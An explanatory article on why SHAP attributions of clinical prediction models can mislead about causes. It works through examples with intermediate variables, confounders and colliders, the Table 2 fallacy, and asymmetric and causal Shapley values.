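# Why SHAP explanations of clinical prediction models can mislead about causes: intermediate variables and redundant predictors

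## How SHAP splits a prediction among predictors

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the output of a statistical or machine-learning model among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, building on the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory. In medicine, researchers mostly apply SHAP to clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition from measured characteristics such as age, blood pressure or smoking status. Statisticians call these characteristics predictors, and machine-learning researchers call them features. For one patient, each predictor receives a SHAP value, or attribution, which is its share of the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction.

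How often clinical researchers use SHAP depends on the field. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 used some method of explanation, most often SHAP, and usually as a ranking of predictors over the whole cohort. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found SHAP in only 7 of 169 studies.

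Readers easily mistake a ranking of predictors for a list of causes. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg, warn against this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's own documentation.

### Prediction and intervention

The SCORE2 model estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. Developers fit such a model to records of people whose outcomes they know, adjusting it until its predicted risks are as close as possible to those outcomes. The model succeeds if its predictions are also accurate for new patients from a similar population.

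As Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a model can meet this objective without any causal knowledge. It can use anything that tends to accompany the outcome. For example, knowing who uses a walking frame would help a model predict hip fractures, because people who use one are frailer on average, but taking the frames away would not prevent fractures and would probably cause some.

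Asking what would happen to a patient's risk if the patient stopped smoking is a different kind of question, because it compares two futures of the same person and the data contain at most one of them. Randomised trials get around this by assigning the intervention at random. Without a trial, researchers need assumptions, chiefly that they have accounted for whatever influences both the exposure and the outcome. Carriero and colleagues note that such assumptions typically hold for at most one variable in a model, for instance a treatment. So even carefully building a model to estimate the effect of one variable does not justify interpreting its other predictors causally. They therefore class SHAP output as a description of how a model combines its predictors and, indirectly, of patterns in the development data.

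### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among members who have contributed unequally. His method treats the members as joining one at a time and credits each with the resulting rise in earnings. Because that rise can depend on who has already joined, each member's share is the average of their credits over every possible order. If two people earn nothing alone and 10 together, whoever joins second is credited with the whole 10. Each person is second in one of the two orders, so each receives 5.

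For a prediction, the predictors take the place of the members. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the share of predictor i as

φ(i) = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of predictors, the sum runs over all M! orders of adding them, and S is the set of predictors that come before i in a given order. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output given only the values of the predictors in S. Each term in the sum is therefore the change in expected output from also learning the value of predictor i.

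Ten predictors have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 1,024 subsets. Because many orders place the same set S ahead of predictor i, a program can work with subsets instead of orders. It gives each subset the weight |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, where M is the number of predictors. This weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before i. The number of subsets still doubles with every added predictor, so programs commonly evaluate a random sample of subsets and approximate the rest, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *shapr*, a paper on their own SHAP software.

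The shares have a fixed total. In any single order, each step begins at the expected output where the previous step ended, so the intermediate values cancel and only the two ends remain: the expected output with every predictor known, minus the expected output with none known. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, observe that since this holds for each order, it also holds for any average over orders. Hence

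φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(M) = patient's prediction − average prediction

Lundberg and Lee call this rule local accuracy. It makes SHAP convenient for charts, because the bars add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the model's average prediction. It also fixes the total credit for a given patient and model, so if one predictor gets more, the others together get less.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that an absent input receives a share of zero. The second, consistency, is that a predictor's share does not fall if the model changes so that the predictor adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. This result holds for a given value function and does not determine which one to use, so it is a weaker reason to trust SHAP than is often assumed. Chen and colleagues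 stress that there is more than one way to represent a model as a game.

### Filling in the unknown predictors

The value function equals the average prediction when no predictors are known and the patient's own prediction when all are known. When only some are known, SHAP has to substitute values for the rest, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. The two common versions of SHAP differ in how they choose those values.

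Marginal SHAP fills in the unknown predictors from the whole population, ignoring what the known ones imply about them:

v(S) = E[f(s, R)]

In this formula f is the model, s stands for the patient's values on the known predictors, R for the remaining predictors, and E for the average over R. Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown predictors from patients who resemble this one on the known predictors:

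v(S) = E[f(s, R) | s]

Suppose a model's predictors include age and blood pressure, and we know only that a patient is 75. Marginal SHAP pairs that age with the blood pressures of everyone, including 30-year-olds, while conditional SHAP uses only the blood pressures of people aged about 75.

Marginal SHAP can give the model combinations of values that no patient has. For example, it can pair a very high serum creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, with a normal filtration rate, even though laboratories calculate the filtration rate from creatinine. Jullum and colleagues object that the model's output for such a patient has little practical relevance, since nothing like it occurred in training. Conditional SHAP avoids these combinations but requires estimating how the unknown predictors vary for every set of known ones, which is much harder to compute. It can also give a share of the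 prediction to a predictor that the model does not use, if that predictor carries information about one that it does use. Chen and colleagues describe marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on what one wants to learn.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form but proposed computing it by treating the predictors as independent, which gives the marginal form. According to Jullum and colleagues, nearly all later software has followed that computation, with two partial exceptions. A variant of the TreeSHAP algorithm, for models made of decision trees, is meant to estimate conditional values but is often badly biased, and the software package shapiq offers a simple regression method for estimating them. A SHAP chart in a clinical paper is therefore most likely marginal unless the paper specifies otherwise.

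Chen and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the marginal form "interventional", which can also mislead. The intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the patient's treatment, and it deliberately breaks the link between known and unknown predictors.

### A worked example with two independent predictors

Many clinical models calculate log-odds and then convert them to a probability. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so log-odds of 0 correspond to a risk of 50%. Logistic regression adds up its terms on this scale.

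Consider an invented logistic regression for kidney disease with two predictors:

log-odds = −5 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × smoker

The variable "smoker" is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the average age is 60, a quarter of the population smokes, and smoking is equally common at every age, so knowing one predictor gives no information about the other. The patient is a 70-year-old smoker.

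| Known predictors | Expected log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −5 + 3.0 + 0.2 = −1.8 |
| Age only | −5 + 3.5 + 0.2 = −1.3 |
| Smoking only | −5 + 3.0 + 0.8 = −1.2 |
| Age and smoking | −5 + 3.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 |

If age comes first, the expected log-odds rise by 0.5 for age (from −1.8 to −1.3) and then by 0.6 for smoking (from −1.3 to −0.7). If smoking comes first, they rise by 0.6 for smoking and then by 0.5 for age. The order makes no difference, so the averages are 0.5 and 0.6. Their sum, 1.1, is the difference between the average log-odds of −1.8 and the patient's −0.7. The marginal and conditional forms agree here because smokers have the same age distribution as non-smokers.

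Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent predictors, a SHAP value is the predictor's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the mean. For age this is 0.05 × (70 − 60) = 0.5, and for smoking it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. A non-smoker of the same age has a SHAP value of 0.8 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.2 for smoking.

As one would expect, the older patient receives a positive share for age and the smoker a positive share for smoking. A ten-year change in age moves both the SHAP value for age and the prediction by 0.5. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that in additive models, where each predictor contributes a separate term, SHAP values recover such changes exactly. When predictors interact, a plot of SHAP values against age can look orderly and still misstate how the prediction changes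 with age.

The smoker's SHAP value for smoking is 0.6, although the coefficient is 0.8, because SHAP compares the patient with a population in which a quarter already smoke. In a clinic where every patient smoked, the mean of the smoking variable would be 1, and the SHAP value for smoking would be zero for all of them, even with the coefficient still at 0.8. A SHAP value of zero therefore doesn't mean that smoking matters little in the model.

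The effect of order also depends on the scale. Age's 0.5 step on the log-odds scale raises the risk from 14% to 21% (7 percentage points) if age comes first, and from 23% to 33% (10 points) if it comes after smoking. SHAP on the probability scale averages the probabilities themselves, so its exact figures would differ somewhat, but the order would still matter, even for independent predictors.

### Reading the charts

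Clinicians see two kinds of SHAP chart. Some cover a whole cohort (bar charts and bee-swarm plots), and others break down a single patient's risk (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*).

The usual chart for one patient is the waterfall plot. It starts at the average prediction, adds one bar for each predictor, and ends at the patient's prediction. For the invented smoker, it would start at −1.8, go up by 0.5 and 0.6, and end at −0.7. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, shows a real example for one patient from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The type of chest pain has the largest negative bar, at −0.15, and the slope of the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram, nearly cancels it at +0.14. These values are on the probability scale, so this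 patient's type of chest pain accounts for a shift of 15 percentage points down from the average prediction, and the ST slope for 14 points up. They do not mean that this kind of chest pain protects the heart. The tutorial cautions that a predictor with a high SHAP value may be standing in for an unmeasured variable.

A bee-swarm plot shows the SHAP values of many patients together. Each predictor has its own row, and each patient is one dot in every row. The SHAP documentation page *beeswarm plot* explains that a dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value and its colour shows whether the patient's value on that predictor is high or low. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. In the invented model, the row for smoking would have two clumps, with a quarter of the dots at +0.6 in the "high" colour and the rest at −0.2 in the "low" colour. The row for age would be a continuous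 band from low ages on the left to high ages on the right, so a reader can quickly see that higher age goes with higher predicted risk in this model.

The rows appear in order of global importance, which is the average of a predictor's absolute SHAP values over all patients. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative shares from cancelling. Most papers report this ranking as a bar chart of the averages. The ranking depends both on how strongly a predictor moves the prediction and on how much the predictor varies between patients. According to the SHAP documentation, the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large effects, and a user can sort by the largest absolute value instead.

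In the invented model, smoking has a global importance of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30. If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, people are on average about eight years from the mean, and age has an importance of about 0.40. If only 5% of the population smoked, the importance of smoking would fall to about 0.08, while each smoker's own SHAP value for smoking would rise from 0.60 to 0.76. The coefficient would not change, and smoking would be no less dangerous to each smoker.

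### Causes, intermediate variables and effects

These charts don't show which predictors are causes. To add that information, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second. For example, a small causal graph might have an arrow from smoking to hypertension and another from hypertension to kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues use this graph and two other small patterns, in each of which the predictors of a disease can differ from its causes.

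In the smoking graph, hypertension is an intermediate variable, or mediator, because it lies on the causal path between smoking and kidney disease. Smoking is an upstream cause, meaning that it affects the outcome partly or wholly by changing another measured variable.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, diabetes damages the kidneys and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, so people on insulin have more kidney disease than others even if insulin doesn't harm the kidneys. A model without a record of diabetes can use insulin prescriptions to help predict kidney disease.

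A collider is a common effect of two variables. Old age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely, so hospitalization is a collider. A study of only hospital patients selects on this collider, which can distort or even reverse the relation between age and kidney disease. Younger people are seldom in hospital without a serious illness, whereas older people are there for many reasons.

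The total effect of a cause is everything that changing it does to the outcome. For smoking and kidney disease, it includes the harm smoking does by raising blood pressure. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the intermediate variables under consideration, which in this example is the harm smoking would still do if blood pressure were held fixed. If smoking damaged the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, its direct effect would be zero, but its total effect could still be large. A doctor who advises a patient to quit cares about the total effect, because the patient's blood pressure may fall as a result. The direct effect also depends on which intermediate variables are included. If the graph leaves out blood pressure, the whole effect of smoking counts as direct.

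Heskes and colleagues apply the same distinction to a model's prediction. In their account, a predictor has a direct effect on the prediction when its own value enters the model, and an indirect effect when setting it would shift the likely values of other predictors that are still unknown. Marginal SHAP draws the unknown predictors from the same population whatever the known ones are, so it can contain only direct effects. In the invented model this leaves out nothing, because age and smoking do not influence each other.

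## Smoking, hypertension and kidney disease: a simulated model that ranks a real cause last

Many clinical predictors influence each other, unlike age and smoking in the invented model. Carriero and colleagues built a small simulation to show how much a SHAP chart can then differ from the causes of a disease. Nobody has a complete list of causes for real patients to check a chart against, but in a simulation the researchers specify the causes themselves. Carriero and colleagues posted their article in August 2025 and published it as an editorial in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* that December.

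### The simulated patients

The causal graph behind the data has seven variables, in three patterns that meet at kidney disease:

- smoking → hypertension → kidney disease
- age → kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease → hospitalization
- diabetes → kidney disease, and diabetes → insulin prescription

Each arrow means that one variable increases another, and no arrow runs directly from smoking to kidney disease. The clinical names are only examples of what the variables could represent, so the results apply to SHAP and prediction models, not to the effects of smoking or insulin in actual patients.

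The hypothetical task is to diagnose kidney disease in hospitalized patients suspected of having it. The hospital records smoking status, hypertension, age and whether the patient has an insulin prescription as predictors, but it does not record diabetes. Hospitalization isn't a predictor either, but it affects the data because they include only hospitalized patients.

Carriero and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 simulated patients using XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. On 100,000 new patients from the same simulation, its AUROC was 0.80, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient with kidney disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it 80% of the time. The model was also well calibrated, so its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred, and a developer would see nothing suspicious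 in these results.

They explained the model with TreeSHAP, taking the average prediction from 5,000 randomly chosen patients in the development data. On the resulting bee-swarm plot of all 20,000 patients, insulin prescription ranked first and smoking last.

### Why smoking came last

In this graph, smoking affects the kidneys only through hypertension. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have hypertension, and that kidney disease affects 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Among 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers, the cases of kidney disease would be as follows.

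| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With hypertension | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Without hypertension | 20 of 400 (5%) | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| Everyone | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |

A model with hypertension among its inputs can separate the top row from the middle one. Within each of these rows, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk, so smoking status can't improve the prediction. The model's output therefore need not depend on smoking, and marginal SHAP assigns zero to a predictor that never changes the output. In practice, XGBoost also fits some random variation in its 20,000 patients, so the SHAP values for smoking need not be exactly zero.

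In the bottom row, smokers have 45 more cases per 1,000 than non-smokers. Nothing else in the graph influences who smokes, so this difference is the total effect of smoking. If none of the 1,000 smokers had ever smoked, about 95 of them would have kidney disease instead of 140.

Restricting the data to hospital patients doesn't change the result for smoking. In the graph, smoking affects admission only through hypertension and kidney disease, so it still adds nothing to the prediction once the model includes hypertension.

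Carriero and colleagues say smoking ranks low because hypertension and smoking contain largely interchangeable information about kidney disease. Their graph doesn't quite support this, because hypertension can replace smoking as a predictor but not the other way round. Among the non-smokers in the table, kidney disease is four times as common in people with hypertension as in people without it. Hypertension therefore receives nearly all the credit instead of sharing it with smoking.

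The ranking also depends on what the hospital records. Without hypertension in the data, the model would have relied on smoking, and SHAP would have given smoking credit, although the causes of kidney disease would have been the same. In the simulation, the model receives hypertension exactly as it acts on the kidneys, but a real record that contains only "yes" or "no" for hypertension gives little information about how high a patient's blood pressure has been or for how long. Smoking might then keep some credit because it helps the model estimate this missing information.

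### From "the model does not need it" to "it is not a cause"

A reader who concludes from the chart that smoking doesn't cause kidney disease first infers from smoking's low SHAP values that the model doesn't need it as a predictor, and then infers from this that smoking is not a cause.

In the simulation, a reader can correctly infer that the model doesn't need smoking, because its predictions would be about as good without that column. The same inference can fail elsewhere, as in the clinic where every patient smoked and the SHAP values for smoking were zero although its coefficient was not.

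A model may not need a predictor that causes the disease, because its other inputs may already provide the same information. A characteristic is a cause if changing it would change the outcome, including through changes in other characteristics. In the simulated example, smoking adds nothing to the prediction but accounts for 45 cases per 1,000 smokers.

A doctor could easily pass this confusion on to a patient. Suppose the doctor enters a smoker with hypertension into the model, then changes "smoker" to "non-smoker". The predicted risk is still 20%, because the entry for hypertension hasn't changed. The patient might conclude that smoking made no difference, when it may have caused the hypertension. The graph doesn't show whether quitting now would lower the patient's blood pressure. Predictive models implicitly assume that people will go on behaving as they did in the data, as Dillon and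 colleagues note, and a patient who quits breaks that assumption.

A low SHAP value can therefore come from quite different situations.

| Situation | Why the SHAP value is low | What changing the characteristic would do |
|---|---|---|
| The characteristic has no effect, such as month of birth | It gives no information about the outcome | Nothing |
| It acts through an intermediate variable in the model, as smoking does here | The intermediate variable already contains its information | Possibly a great deal |
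| The model contains a near-duplicate, such as a second measure of smoking | The model relies on the duplicate or divides the credit | Possibly a great deal |
| Almost all patients have the same value | Few patients depart from the average | Possibly a great deal |

The chart looks much the same in all four cases. A developer can easily check a table of patient characteristics to see whether a predictor varies, and correlations to find near-duplicates. The developer can also refit the model without hypertension to see whether smoking gains credit. If it does, the two share information about the outcome, but the refit can't show why. Smoking might cause hypertension, or a third factor, such as stress, might lead to both. Telling these apart requires knowledge from outside the data set.

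Medical authors who warn against reading SHAP values as causal are usually concerned with high values. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article from June 2026, says that readers often mistake important predictors for causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without noticing. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper from October 2026 about live births after assisted reproduction, cautions that the high importance of embryo quality does not show that improving it would raise the chance of a birth. The smoking result calls for the same caution about low values. A cause ranked last may attract less attention because its bar is short.

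### Age and insulin

The SHAP results for two of the other three predictors were also misleading. In the graph, older age makes kidney disease more likely, but the SHAP chart showed lower predicted risks for older patients. This reversal is collider bias, caused by restricting the data to hospital patients.

Carriero and colleagues point out that the reversed relation nonetheless accurately describes the patients in the data. A hospital that admits similar patients could reasonably keep age in its model. Clinicians sometimes judge a model by whether its explanations agree with medical knowledge, and that standard would have counted against this model even though it predicts well. In the general population, though, the model would probably get the relation with age wrong.

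Insulin ranked first although it has no effect on kidney disease in the causal graph. It stood in for diabetes, a confounder the hospital did not record. If diabetes had been among the predictors, insulin would probably have lost most of its importance. Stopping insulin because of the chart would prevent no kidney disease and would probably harm patients.

Carriero and colleagues had to explain a discrepancy between the SHAP values and the graph for three of the four predictors, all except hypertension. They chose the three patterns because each one makes SHAP values misleading about causes, and a simulation shows that this can happen, not how often it does in published models. However, the patterns are not unusual, and neither the AUROC nor the calibration revealed any of them.

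### Describing, predicting and explaining

Carriero and colleagues interpret these results using the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between statistical models built to describe, to predict and to explain. A model's purpose determines what its output means.

Description summarises patterns in the available data, such as which characteristics are more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it. Prediction aims to estimate new patients' risks accurately, using information that doctors can easily obtain. Explanation, in this scheme, means finding out how a characteristic, exposure or treatment affects the outcome, preferably with a randomised experiment.

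Carriero and colleagues argue that an "explanation" of a clinical prediction model is a description, not a causal explanation. Asking which characteristics contribute to a model's prediction of breast cancer is close to asking which characteristics are more common in women who have it, since the model learned its patterns from the same records. In the simulated hospital, the SHAP chart correctly describes a group of patients in which insulin prescriptions are associated with kidney disease and smoking adds no predictive information once hypertension is known.

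People often propose replacing complicated models with simple ones that can be read directly, but a simple model would still rank smoking last because it would learn from the same associations. Carriero and colleagues agree that methods such as SHAP add some uncertainty of their own, because they simplify what a complicated model does. A readable model would remove only that uncertainty.

### The same mistake in regression tables

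Epidemiologists knew this problem from ordinary regression before SHAP existed. In a typical paper on patient data, the first table describes the patients and the second gives each variable's adjusted association with the outcome, all from a single model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the error after that second table. Readers tend to interpret all of its rows in the same way, usually as total effects, although the rows may not all estimate the same kind of effect.

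Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking affect the risk of stroke and, in their assumed causal graph, the risk of HIV infection too. Age also affects smoking. The researchers therefore adjust for both:

log-odds of stroke = β0 + β1 × HIV + β2 × smoking + β3 × age

If the graph is right, β1 is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke, for people of a given age and smoking level. The coefficient β2 is only a direct effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Similarly, β3 is the effect of ageing with both smoking and HIV held fixed. The model and all three coefficients are correct, but only β1 is the total effect that most readers will be looking for.

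The problem gets worse if some unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV remains valid, since adjusting for smoking and age still removes the confounding. The estimate for smoking is biased because smoking now shares a cause with stroke. Adjusting for smoking, which the HIV estimate requires, also biases the estimate for age. Smoking is a common effect of age and the unmeasured factor, so adjusting for it creates a spurious association between the two.

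The kidney example has the same structure. A logistic regression fitted to the invented table gives smoking an odds ratio of 1.55 when smoking is the only predictor, and 1.00, or no association, when hypertension is added. An odds ratio of 1.00 means a coefficient of zero, so marginal SHAP gives every patient a value of zero for smoking. The SHAP chart is therefore another way of displaying the second table.

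Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the exposure under study, or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their example, the total effect of smoking comes from a model without HIV, and the total effect of age comes from a model with age alone. This advice can't be applied to a SHAP ranking, because the ranking explains one model with one fixed set of predictors.

Something similar happened with real patients early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) analysed the records of 17 million adults in England, of whom 10,926 died with COVID-19. After adjustment for all the variables in their model, current smokers had a hazard ratio of 0.89 compared with people who had never smoked, meaning their rate of death with COVID-19 was 11% lower. This seemed to support an idea then in circulation that nicotine might protect against the disease.

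Williamson and colleagues added the other variables one at a time to find out what explained the result. Most of the change came from chronic respiratory disease, which smoking causes. When they adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.18. That interval includes 1, so the data didn't establish harm. The researchers concluded that the fully adjusted ratio couldn't be interpreted causally, and that the data didn't support a protective effect of nicotine.

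Holding an intermediate variable fixed can reduce a harmful effect to zero, but it can't by itself make smoking look protective. In *Table 2 Fallacy*, lecture slides that use the same study, Tennant suggests how collider bias could do so, with diabetes as the example. Smoking and some unmeasured condition both contribute to diabetes, and the unmeasured condition also raises the risk of death from COVID-19. Among people with diabetes, non-smokers are then more likely to have the unmeasured condition, since something other than smoking must account for their diabetes. This makes smokers look safer by comparison. The same could apply to chronic respiratory disease.

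A fall in an estimate after adjustment doesn't show that the added variable is an intermediate. The hazard ratio for hypertension also fell, from 1.09 adjusted for age and sex to 0.89 in the full model, and Williamson and colleagues traced the fall mainly to diabetes and obesity. But obesity raises blood pressure, so it is at least partly a confounder, and there is good reason to adjust for it when estimating the effect of hypertension. Someone estimating the total effect of smoking, however, should leave out respiratory disease. Both hazard ratios fell, so we need to know the causal graph to tell which adjustment was appropriate.

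Researchers disagree about how useful a ranking is when it isn't read causally. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise against ranking the contributions of predictors at all, because the size and even the sign of each contribution depends on which other predictors are in the model. They discuss a model for blood clots in cancer patients in which an automatic procedure kept two of about twenty candidate predictors, the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood after clotting has begun, so it is a sign of a clot and not a cause. A researcher who wanted to know whether chemotherapy causes clots would need a different model, one that includes age, sex and the site and size of the tumour but leaves out the platelet count, because chemotherapy may act through it.

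Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, are more lenient. They accept tables of many adjusted associations when a disease is new or when the aim is to find hypotheses for later studies, provided that authors write "associated with" and avoid terms such as "protective factor". This seems reasonable for SHAP charts used to describe a model, and developers need some such chart to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. But when a ranking is used to find hypotheses about causes, it has a bias that careful wording doesn't remove. If the model contains the intermediate variables, the ranking will tend to place them above their causes, and a researcher who follows up only the top few predictors may never get to smoking.

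## Why the cause loses credit: the calculation for one cause and one intermediate variable

In the kidney simulation, it is hard to trace which predictors received smoking's credit, because the model had four predictors and many trees. With two predictors and a one-line model, the whole calculation can be done by hand. The example below uses invented numbers and the general formulas that Heskes and colleagues derive for this case.

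### Smoking that acts only through blood pressure

Let A be a patient's exposure to smoking and X the patient's blood pressure. Both are in standardised units, so a value of 0 is average and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Smoking raises blood pressure as follows:

X = 0.6 × A + noise

The noise is everything else that affects blood pressure, and it has nothing to do with smoking. Patients with a = 1 therefore have a blood pressure of 0.6 on average. The disease depends on blood pressure alone, and a well-fitted model has picked this up. It receives both predictors but uses only one:

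f = x

The output is a risk score in arbitrary units, with an average of 0. The patient has a = 1 and x = 1, so the prediction is 1, and SHAP divides a total of 1 between smoking and blood pressure.

The first step is to calculate the expected output for every set of known predictors.

| Known predictors | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0 | 0.6 |
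| Blood pressure only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when smoking alone is known. Marginal SHAP then uses the population's average blood pressure, which is 0, and conditional SHAP uses the average among patients who smoke as much as this one, which is 0.6.

Smoking and blood pressure can be added in two orders, and each predictor's share is the average of what it adds in each order. In marginal SHAP, smoking adds 0 in both orders, so its share is 0 and blood pressure's is 1. In conditional SHAP, smoking adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. Blood pressure adds 1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.7.

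The total effect of smoking is 0.6, because one more unit of smoking raises blood pressure by 0.6 and the score by the same amount. Marginal SHAP leaves out all of it. Conditional SHAP leaves out half, because in half of the orders blood pressure is already known and adding smoking does not change the expected score.

A cause loses more credit when the model includes more of the intermediate variables between it and the outcome. Suppose that smoking raises blood pressure only by stiffening the arteries, and that the model also receives a measure of arterial stiffness. Smoking now adds to the prediction only if it comes before both arterial stiffness and blood pressure. That happens in a third of the orders, so its conditional share falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

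The shares of credit cannot match the total effects of both predictors, because the shares must add up to 1 and the effects add up to 1.6 (0.6 for smoking and 1 for blood pressure). That sum counts the 0.6 twice, once as the effect of smoking and once as part of the effect of blood pressure. A method with a fixed total has to credit the 0.6 to one predictor or split it between them.

### Adding the cause first

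Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed giving the shared part to the cause. They keep the idea of adding predictors one at a time but let some orders count more than others:

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here π is an order, w(π) is its weight, S is the set of predictors before i in that order, and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. Asymmetric Shapley values give zero weight to any order that puts an effect before its known cause, and equal weights to the rest. Frye and colleagues use the conditional method for the unknown predictors.

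In the example, only the order with smoking first remains. Smoking gets 0.6, which is its total effect, and blood pressure gets 0.4, which is how far this patient's blood pressure lies above the average for people who smoke as much.

The change removes symmetry, one of the conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Symmetry requires equal shares for two predictors that carry identical information about the prediction. Frye and colleagues argue that this is undesirable when one of the two is known to cause the other, because a user may want the cause to have all the credit. The shares still add up to the same total.

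Calculating asymmetric Shapley values does not require a complete causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other characteristics, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict many of the later characteristics. In this example, a cause at the start of a causal path regained its credit in real data, but nobody knows the true effect of sex in these records, so the example cannot show that the asymmetric value is right.

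Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric values are sensitive to mistakes in the assumed causal order. Their example is a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two yes/no predictors is present and 0 otherwise. The predictors are unrelated, and each is present half the time, so the average output is 0.5. For a person with exactly one of them, learning the value of one predictor leaves the expected output at 0.5, and then learning the other raises it to 1. Averaging over both orders gives each predictor 0.25. If a user declares that one predictor causes the other, the supposed cause's asymmetric share drops to 0 and the other's rises to 0.5, even if the declared effect has zero strength.

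### Fitting the model without blood pressure

A developer can also recover the effect of smoking with ordinary marginal SHAP by taking blood pressure out of the model. The best prediction from smoking alone is

f = 0.6 × a

When smoking is the only predictor, it gets all the credit, 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6. Westreich and Greenland recommend the same remedy for regression tables, a separate model for the effect of interest.

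Refitting the model also explains the conditional share of 0.3. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes conditional SHAP as approximately the change in prediction when a developer refits the model with an extra predictor, averaged over the sets of predictors it could join. Adding smoking to a model with no predictors changes this patient's prediction by 0.6, and adding it to a model that already has blood pressure changes nothing, so the average is 0.3. The paper notes that this interpretation holds only for certain kinds of model.

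The refit gives the total effect only because the example has no confounder of smoking and blood pressure, such as heavy drinking.

### Adding a direct effect

Smoking probably harms the body in other ways than by raising blood pressure. Suppose the outcome, and with it the model, also depends on smoking directly:

f = 0.2 × a + x

The patient's prediction is now 1.2. The total effect of smoking is 0.8, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.6 passes through blood pressure.

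In marginal SHAP, smoking adds 0.2 and blood pressure adds 1 in either order, so these are their shares. In conditional SHAP, knowing only that a = 1 gives an expected output of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. People with x = 1 have an average smoking exposure of 0.6, because the association is the same in both directions in standardised units. Knowing only that x = 1 therefore gives an expected output of 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.12. Smoking adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.2 − 1.12 = 0.08 if it comes second, which averages to 0.44. Blood pressure gets the remaining 0.76.

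The figure of 1.12 is correct as a prediction, but it would be wrong as the result of an intervention. A drug that raised someone's blood pressure would not make that person a smoker. Heskes and colleagues designed causal Shapley values to respect this difference. They define the value function as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

In this formula, X stands for all the predictors and X_S for those in the set S. The term "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting the known predictors to the patient's values instead of only observing them. Setting smoking to 1 changes the expected blood pressure, but setting blood pressure to 1 leaves smoking at its average of 0. With only blood pressure known, the expected output is therefore 1 instead of 1.12. Smoking adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.5, and blood pressure gets 0.7.

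| Method | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.40 |

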